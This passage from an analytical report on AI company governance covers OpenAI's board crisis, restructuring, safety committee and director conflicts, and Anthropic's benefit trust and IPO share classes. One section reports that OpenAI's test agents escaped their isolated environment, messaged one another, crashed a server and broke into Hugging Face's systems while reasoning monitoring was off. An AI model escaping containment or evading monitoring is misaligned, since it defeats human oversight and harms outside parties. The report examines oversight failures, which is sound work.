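Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle any of this. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury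 rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

### Why the legal power was not enough

OpenAI's board had formal authority over the company, but its employees and Microsoft had much of the real authority. *Amoral Drift* bases its explanation on an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that a listed company with a social mission tends to lose that mission. Each small shareholder, they argue, feels too unimportant to be responsible for the outcome and will sell to a bidder who promises higher profits, so the board puts profit first to avoid a takeover. The usual defence is to move power from shareholders to the board.

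OpenAI had done that about as thoroughly as a company can, but the pressure came instead from what *Amoral Drift* calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who provide something the company cannot replace and also own a share of its future profits. Employees who earn only a salary usually want a stable employer, while those with valuable shares have more to gain from fast, risky growth. OpenAI had many such shareholding employees because start-ups have little cash and pay partly in shares.

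Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing power. Altman had told an interviewer a few months earlier that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft did not have to threaten a cutoff in November, because its job offers put enough pressure on the board. A threat to resign is normally weak, since people who carry it out lose their income. Nadella's offer would have spared OpenAI's employees most of that loss and let them keep working with Altman and one another.

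As more employees signed the letter, the pressure on the rest to sign grew. An employee who stayed after 700 colleagues had left would have had worthless shares and no one to work with, so even someone who agreed with the board had reason to sign. According to a trial report on SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

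Campbell's testimony is a problem for *Amoral Drift*, which admits it can only speculate about what happened. The letter does not show how many people signed to protect their shares, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because they thought a damaged OpenAI would serve the mission better than none. But all three groups put the same pressure on the board.

Microsoft also influenced who replaced the departing directors. Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about candidates, and he objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him, which was legally true.

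*Amoral Drift* considers two ways to weaken such pressure. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety targets, but these awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. It could also pay employees and suppliers in cash raised by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it keeps to its mission. But few investors would want such bonds, and AI developers need a great deal of money.

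Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, concluded that creative company structures can help for a while but "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). The events at OpenAI support him, whatever anyone's motives were. If the directors had held firm, most of the staff could have continued similar work at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to OpenAI's mission, whereas a government can set rules for both companies.

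Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry instead that such boards have too much power. They call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians" and found only one earlier example, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. According to the abstract on LexBlog, the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One failure at an ice cream company is weak evidence about AI developers, but OpenAI's directors also ended up further from their goal. Campbell was concerned that their replacements lacked their safety experience.

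### The case for better preparation

The dismissal may have failed because the board handled it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Nadella, who had no warning and could not get clear reasons afterwards, called the process "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

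The directors had not secured their interim chief executive's support either, and each side was waiting for the other to explain the decision to the staff. Toner testified that Murati would not tell her own team how much her complaints had contributed to it. According to Field, Toner thought Murati wanted to know who would win before she took a side, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had apparently told the directors that she would stay only if they could make the decision look legitimate.

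The directors moved quickly and in secret because they feared that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he found out. In October, after Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, he had discussed with Sutskever removing her from the board, an idea Sutskever at one point supported. The four directors were a majority of the six-member board, but two new members loyal to Altman would have left them with four votes out of eight. But they could have refused to appoint anyone, so waiting a few more weeks would have been dangerous mainly if one of them changed sides, as Sutskever did three days after the announcement.

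A calculation with invented numbers shows how much preparation could matter. Suppose a director thinks OpenAI is worth 60 to the mission under Altman, 80 under a new chief executive if the staff stay, and 10 if most of them leave. If *p* is the chance that they stay, dismissing Altman is worthwhile only if

80*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 60,

which means that *p* must be above about 71 percent. If the director trusts Altman so little that the company is worth only 30 under him, 29 percent is enough. By Monday, with nearly everyone's name on the letter, *p* may have been 5 percent. Standing firm was then worth 13.5, so even the second director would have taken Altman back. The reversal therefore does not show that the directors had changed their minds about him.

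Better preparation would probably have raised *p*. The directors could have hired a law firm first, interviewed the people named in the memo, secured a successor willing to defend the decision, and told Microsoft and the staff as much as they safely could. If they had published an account of specific falsehoods and Murati had backed it in public, it would have been much harder to dismiss than one sentence about candour. It would also have exposed the directors to a lawsuit from Altman and exposed their sources to retaliation.

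But preparation could not have changed the share sale, the demand for OpenAI's researchers or the company's dependence on Microsoft's computers. Nadella would still have wanted to keep Altman away from Google, and he could have made the same job offers. The directors' mistakes may have decided the outcome, but even a well-prepared board would have needed most of the staff to accept its reasons for dismissing Altman.

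### Acting and losing

Unlike the directors in the earlier cases, OpenAI's independent directors distrusted the information they received, compared notes without the chief executive present, and acted on their doubts. Enron's directors approved a conflict of interest three times, and Boeing's waited 25 days to discuss a fatal crash. None of OpenAI's three independent directors owed a fortune to Altman, whereas some of Tesla's directors owed theirs to Musk. OpenAI's directors were willing to oppose the chief executive, but effective independence also requires the ability to do so.

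The result helps explain why other boards are cautious. McCormick had good evidence that much of the Tesla board's caution was deference to Musk. But directors who are not beholden to a chief executive may also stay quiet if they expect staff and investors to leave with him.

Researchers studying dismissals cannot easily distinguish a board whose dismissal of a chief executive was reversed from one that never acted. If they compared company records from one year to the next, they would find Altman in charge of OpenAI at the end of both 2022 and 2023, and would count its board among those that had done nothing.

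## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee and overlapping boards

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states, and they pressed OpenAI to change the plan. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a revised plan that left the nonprofit in charge, on terms it had negotiated with the two officials.

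OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), now owns the business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Investors' profits are no longer capped. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the Foundation's holdings had reached about $167 billion by the end of 2025, making it the country's largest charity by estimated assets.

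### What the attorneys general required

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains most of the terms. The Foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the right to remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors.

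Other shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who had opposed OpenAI's plans. If each share carries one vote, these shareholders would have needed about 90 percent of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation when the deal closed. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacements. These investors have much less power over directors than a controlling founder who can replace a whole board within days.

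On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If two more months of testing would cost the company $2 billion in sales, its directors would have to ignore that loss, while the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh it against the benefit of the tests.

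The rule leaves them some room, because a director can often restate a commercial reason as a mission reason. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has argued that OpenAI's commercial success makes the nonprofit's shares worth more, which gives it more to spend on philanthropy. Read literally, the rule excludes this argument from safety decisions, since the Foundation is itself a stockholder. But a director could still say that a delay would give the lead to a less careful developer. That may be true, but an outsider who read the minutes could not tell whether the director's motive was safety or revenue.

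The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation towards speed when it decides whether to release a model. But a few weeks' delay would hardly affect a share price 15 years later, so the warrant may have a larger effect on strategy. Tenfold growth requires an average of about 17 percent a year, and the warrant pays nothing for less, so it rewards plans with some chance of enormous success.

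### The safety committee's powers

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory group led by Taylor, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and Altman left, so the chief executive no longer sat on the committee that reviewed his safety decisions.

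The committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees safety practices in the development and release of models. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can also stop a release that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, which matters because management helps write those thresholds.

OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a new model clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a contract with the military does, or a decision to train a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

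The memorandum's weakest point is access to safety information. Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and must receive the same safety information as the board. But if management does not tell the board about an incident, this clause does not entitle Kolter to hear about it. Boeing's directors similarly relied on what management chose to tell them before the 737 MAX crashes. The memorandum does not require management to report incidents to the committee, though the unpublished contract may.

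### Who sits on the two boards

In November 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

| Foundation director | Background | On OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company | Yes, as chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
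| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive and lawyer | Yes |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor | No, non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | No, non-voting observer |

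OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business moving together. Leaders of other charities were unimpressed, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organisations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles" (*Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026).

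The overlap makes the Foundation's main power much less useful. If OpenAI Group's directors approved something that harmed the mission, the Foundation could remove them, but nine of its eleven directors would be voting on their own removal. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, could object but would be outvoted.

Shared directors do have one advantage, which is that they hear what management tells the company's board. A wholly separate Foundation board might know as little about the company as Penn Central's outside directors knew about their railroad. But making Kolter and Christiano observers gives them much of the same information without a vote on the company's business. OpenAI could keep this benefit without having nine people on both boards by making more Foundation directors observers.

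The memorandum's remedy is annual training for directors who serve on both boards, to ensure they know "their duties are to the mission". Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provide the training, so a company employee helps teach directors to put the charity's interests ahead of the company's. The training may clarify which duty applies, but it will not change the directors' incentives.

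### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has any effect comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model. He said it had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, which had caused delays too, and that nobody had pushed back.

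The testimony counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that the leading AI companies ultimately put money first whenever it conflicts with their missions. Two formal product delays in a fiercely competitive market are at least a partial exception. The informal delays may matter more. A committee that can hold up a release by asking a question has some real authority, because management has to satisfy it before going ahead.

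But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. His account would fit a week's delay to finish paperwork or a three-month delay to repair a dangerous flaw. Similarly, the lack of pushback could mean that management accepted the committee's authority or that the committee asked only for minor delays. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work, in a case where OpenAI was a defendant.

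Still, the board can delay a model without provoking the sort of revolt that reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023. Employees keep their jobs, shares and chief executive during a delay, and Microsoft has no reason to offer them all work. The restructuring left OpenAI about as dependent on its staff and investors as before, so a veto over one release may be more useful than the right to remove the whole board.

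### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be unable to reach the internet or one another. Not For Private Gain, drawing mainly on OpenAI's own reports and presentations, describes several chances to stop them:

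- In May, staff noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant.
- On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- The software that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests.

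OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, by which time Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. OpenAI later called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI systems.

There is no public record of what the committee knew beforehand. If nobody had told it about the earlier episodes, OpenAI had the same kind of gap in reporting as Boeing, and it needs a rule about which incidents must reach the committee. If the committee had heard about them and let the tests continue, the directors' judgement was at fault rather than the reporting, and the committee needs different members or better advice. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing its investigation. Such committees normally do this, but here the committee's own conduct is one of the things to investigate, a difficulty that Wells Fargo's directors also faced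 when they investigated the bank's false accounts.

A veto over releases was also little help in this incident, because the agents did their damage during testing, before there was any release to approve. The committee's authority extends to development, but it can use that authority only if someone tells it about problems as they occur, sometimes within days. California's AI safety law adds little. Not For Private Gain points out that the new safety framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law mostly covers models in use outside the company. An older, broader framework also covers internal use, but OpenAI adopted it voluntarily.

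Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The evidence is thin, because the incident shows that OpenAI contained and monitored its agents badly, but not that any director put profit first. The campaign acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems around the same time, so the cause may have been that the industry did not yet know how to test such models.

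In August, OpenAI paused some of the training and testing of its next model, Astra, and promised new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" for its ability to find and exploit security flaws, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and the company released it within days. The committee has the final say on such releases, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the security incidents, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). The committee therefore presumably approved Astra's release six weeks after the disclosure, possibly for good reasons, but it has not published them.

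### Who works for the committee

The committee's members are part-time directors. At Alces's figure of 17 hours a month each, five of them would together work about half as many hours as one full-time employee. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the Hugging Face episode alone, so part-time directors have to rely on others to tell them what is important.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, though it has hired people to make grants. Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* also suggests that it has no such staff. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a strange description of a nonprofit whose committee can halt the company's releases, even though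 he was answering a question about research. The Foundation could also have advisers whom OpenAI has not announced.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the safety committee lacks staff, the main reason is probably that the Foundation's board has not insisted on them. Most of that board's members also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which would have to pay for the staff.

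The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. A campaign website, *OpenAI Report Card*, nevertheless lists it as one of four teams that OpenAI has dissolved. If OpenAI did disband the team, the safety committee would be worse off, because directors without their own analysts have to rely on the company's.

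### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and helped develop a standard method of training language models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. His job at OpenAI ended too long ago to disqualify him under the stock exchange's test.

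In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that AI may soon automate AI research and improve so fast that people permanently lose control of it. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, though he calls these numbers a rough statement of his beliefs. He does not think the industry, "including OpenAI", is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he wants outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

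Few directors in the earlier cases arrived with so clear a public record of disagreement. The research on banks suggested that expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they already have, and Christiano has stated his. He also knows in detail how such models work, so he can question the company's test results instead of relying on a summary. He serves with another expert, Kolter, whereas John Mack was the only outside director at HBOS with comparable knowledge of the business.

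*OpenAI Report Card* treats Christiano's appointment as a public relations move, made during an uproar over safety and about seven weeks before the deadline for a promise. OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board, but Vélez and Vince, the two directors it added in July, joined both boards. The criticism of the timing may be fair, but OpenAI's motives do not limit what Christiano can do as a director.

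A better objection rests on the wording of the promise. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which most naturally means that one of the directors at the time would give up a seat on the company's board. None did, and OpenAI added a new person instead. However, the terms announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require only that two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the company's board. OpenAI has clearly met that requirement, and even the campaigners behind the report card accept that it did the minimum.

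### The letter from three dismissed employees

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. About a week later they wrote to the safety committee and two internal advisory groups. In the letter, which appears in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

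In much of the letter, the three respond to accusations. All deny leaking information to the news site The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, during the Hugging Face investigation, and they say he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and they say board members and senior executives knew about this work. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and says she reported it within minutes.

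These accounts come from people defending their own conduct, who may have left out information OpenAI had about the outside contacts or the email, so we cannot tell from the letter whether the dismissals were justified. The letter is better evidence about the atmosphere, because Korbak and colleagues were in a good position to know that the limits on outside contact were unclear, and abrupt dismissals under unclear rules would make most people cautious.

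This matters to the committee because employees are one of its few sources of information that management does not prepare. Balesni had discussed his work with board members, so OpenAI's safety staff evidently had a channel to the directors, which Boeing's engineers did not. That channel is useful only if staff are willing to use it. The 2023 board relied on private warnings of this kind.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise of outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and write clear rules for working with other organisations. Their fears about the auditors have not come true. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside groups, including METR, began assessments in November.

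### Directors' business ties

OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so the New York Stock Exchange's independence test does not apply to it. The memorandum instead requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and that the board itself sees no relationship that could compromise their judgement. Unlike the exchange's test, the memorandum's test sets no fixed limits on payments.

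Altman has the largest conflicts of interest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites documents from *Musk v. Altman* and news reports about them, he has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, which is developing fusion power and has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. If a contract with OpenAI raised Helion's value by 10 percent, Altman would gain about $170 million, whether or not the price was good for OpenAI.

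The exchange's test does little to address Altman's investments, because it classifies directors and does not review transactions. As chief executive, he can never count as independent, whatever he owns. A decision by people without a stake, made without Altman in the room, would protect OpenAI. Enron's experience with Fastow shows the danger of relying on procedure alone, although Fastow managed the partnerships that traded with Enron, while Altman's reported conflict comes from owning shares.

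About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, an AI chip maker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all own shares. D'Angelo is supposed to be an independent director. He would pass the exchange's fixed limits, because owning part of a supplier does not count as working for it. He also sits on the safety committee, as Inside Philanthropy notes.

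Suppose D'Angelo left the meeting when the board voted on the Cerebras contract. The committee might later consider slowing the training of a model, which could reduce OpenAI's need for chips and so the value of his Cerebras shares. That decision would probably not be seen as a vote about Cerebras, and a policy that requires directors to step aside only from purchases would not cover it. The effect may be trivial if his stake is small or if OpenAI has to buy the chips anyway, but judging that requires knowing the size of the stake and the terms of the deal.

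Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". The exchange's test is more likely to catch this tie than any other. If Sierra had revenue of $200 million, for example, Taylor would fail the test once its yearly payments to or from OpenAI passed 2 percent of that, or $4 million. A company that builds its products on other companies' models could easily spend that much, but the actual payments are not public. OpenAI describes Taylor as independent, a decision made by the board he chairs.

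Vélez and Vince run banks that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The same test would probably not disqualify them, because their companies are so large. BNY had revenue of about $18.6 billion in 2024, so it could have paid OpenAI roughly $370 million that year without disqualifying Vince, and the limit for Nubank would have been about $230 million. It is also harder to see how these ties would distort a decision about safety. A bank may want new models quickly, but it would suffer more than most customers from one that broke into computer systems. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Taylor's stated reason for choosing them was their experience of using technology in finance on a large scale.

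Together these ties call into question whether OpenAI Group has the majority of independent directors it promised. Altman cannot be independent, and if Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince did not count either, only four of the nine directors would. OpenAI therefore keeps its promise only if the board accepts at least one of Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince as independent, and those four and Altman make up a majority of the board that decides. There is a reasonable case for accepting Vince or Vélez, so OpenAI may well be complying, but by a much smaller margin than its own description of the board suggests.

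The memorandum also requires a conflict-of-interest policy, and audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors. By September 2026 OpenAI had not disclosed the policy's details or the committees' members, according to Not For Private Gain. Without this information, outsiders cannot check whether anyone stepped aside from the Cerebras contract or the talks with Helion. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation in May, and the attorneys general of ten other states asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public, which could happen in 2027.

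A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more, but might not impose a stricter independence standard on the whole board. Because the Foundation alone appoints the directors, OpenAI Group would probably qualify as a controlled company, which the New York Stock Exchange exempts from its rule that a majority of directors be independent. The requirement for an independent majority would then still come mainly from the promise to the attorneys general.

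### The missing progress report

OpenAI Group also agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September and does not seem to have done so since.

The report could settle many of the open questions about the committee, so Not For Private Gain listed what it should contain, including when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and how the board decides who is independent. Outsiders can verify little without this information, as the campaign's own audit of 20 commitments shows. It rated five as met and three as possibly broken, and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign to the contrary.

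The two audits disagree on whether the mission has changed. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from the nonprofit's mission statement, while Not For Private Gain finds that the commitment to leave the mission unchanged has been met. Both audits come from campaigners with a settled view of OpenAI, and the facts they cite are more useful than their letter grades and ratings.

The attorneys general can seek information before the report is ready. Senior executives must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. No outside official had this kind of access to Enron or Tesla. In September 2026 the California attorney general's office announced that it was investigating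 the Hugging Face incident, which gives it a chance to ask what the committee knew before July 21.

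## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave outsiders the job of protecting its mission. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors, and the trustees neither sit on the board nor have a financial stake in the company. But when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, its seven co-founders received a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

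### A shareholder with nothing to gain

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this status alone gives directors too little reason to put the public first when doing so costs shareholders money, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects on people who never deal with the company, for example through national security risks and economic disruption.

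Anthropic therefore created a different kind of shareholder, a trust that holds the only share of Class T stock. The share carries the right to elect and remove directors, but it pays no dividends and has no claim on the company's assets, so the trustees lose no money if they choose a director who would delay a profitable model.

The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must balance that aim against shareholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore those interests in safety decisions.

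The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have chosen their successors since. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must tell the company's nominating committee about new appointments in advance. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, but their main power is choosing directors.

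### A majority that lasted five weeks

Anthropic's first funding agreements, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was due to elect its first director in 2023, but by then the company had replaced it with the trust. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, described the plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

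Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It delayed the majority because it thought a young company worked better with simple governance, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. As a result, the directors elected by the trust could not outvote the others while Anthropic was making many of its early decisions.

In February 2026 a new charter gave the trust the right to elect four of seven directors. On April 14 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority for the first time, about a year before the deadline.

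Just over five weeks later, one of the four, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. If the two groups disagreed, the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees had the right to a majority but went without one for months because they left a seat empty.

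### Who the trustees and directors are

The table lists the members of both bodies in October 2026, when each had one vacancy.

| Person | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the trust | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Head of a national security think tank, former adviser to Senator John McCain |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist, former chairman of the Federal Reserve |
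| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security |
| Reed Hastings | Director chosen by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director chosen by the trust | Former White House official and former finance chief of Microsoft |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director chosen by the trust | Doctor, chief executive of Novartis |
| Dario Amodei | Director | Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, AI researcher |
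| Daniela Amodei | Director, chair of the board | Anthropic's president and co-founder, Dario's sister |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Venture capital investor |

Dario Amodei is the only one of these ten people who has made a career in AI research, and he is the executive the others are supposed to check. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as a group with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The first five trustees, of whom only Shah remains, included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. None of the four current trustees has a comparable background, although Stubbs is used to judging technical evidence.

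Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Choosing directors mainly requires good judgement about people, so this might not matter much if the trustees had chosen AI experts. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan ran drug development at Novartis, so he has experience deciding whether test results justify selling a product that could harm people, but neither man could easily tell whether Anthropic had run the right tests on a model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has two AI researchers.

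The trustees' lack of a financial stake may make such experts harder to find. Many people who understand the most advanced models work for a developer or own shares in one, much as the people who knew banking best worked for HBOS's competitors.

### What the founders received

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The details became public on October 26 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, which sets out five classes of shares.

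| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Together, 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | None |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
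| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

A founder's voting power usually shrinks as a company sells new shares, but the Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Anthropic sold more than a billion Class A shares at $83 each in November without affecting the founders' majority. The public can outvote the founders only if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, in which case, Lichtenberg explains, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

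In a general vote, shareholders now elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of them and holders of preferred stock elected the third, a seat Anthropic created in 2023 to give its investors representation on the board. The founders can now fill all three seats alone. The listing therefore took power from investors but did not change the trust's four seats.

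Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have all pledged to give away 80 percent, which reduces their financial reason to favour growth but does not remove it. A 10 percent fall in the share price would still cost each founder $400 million on the remaining $4 billion.

### What the trust can block

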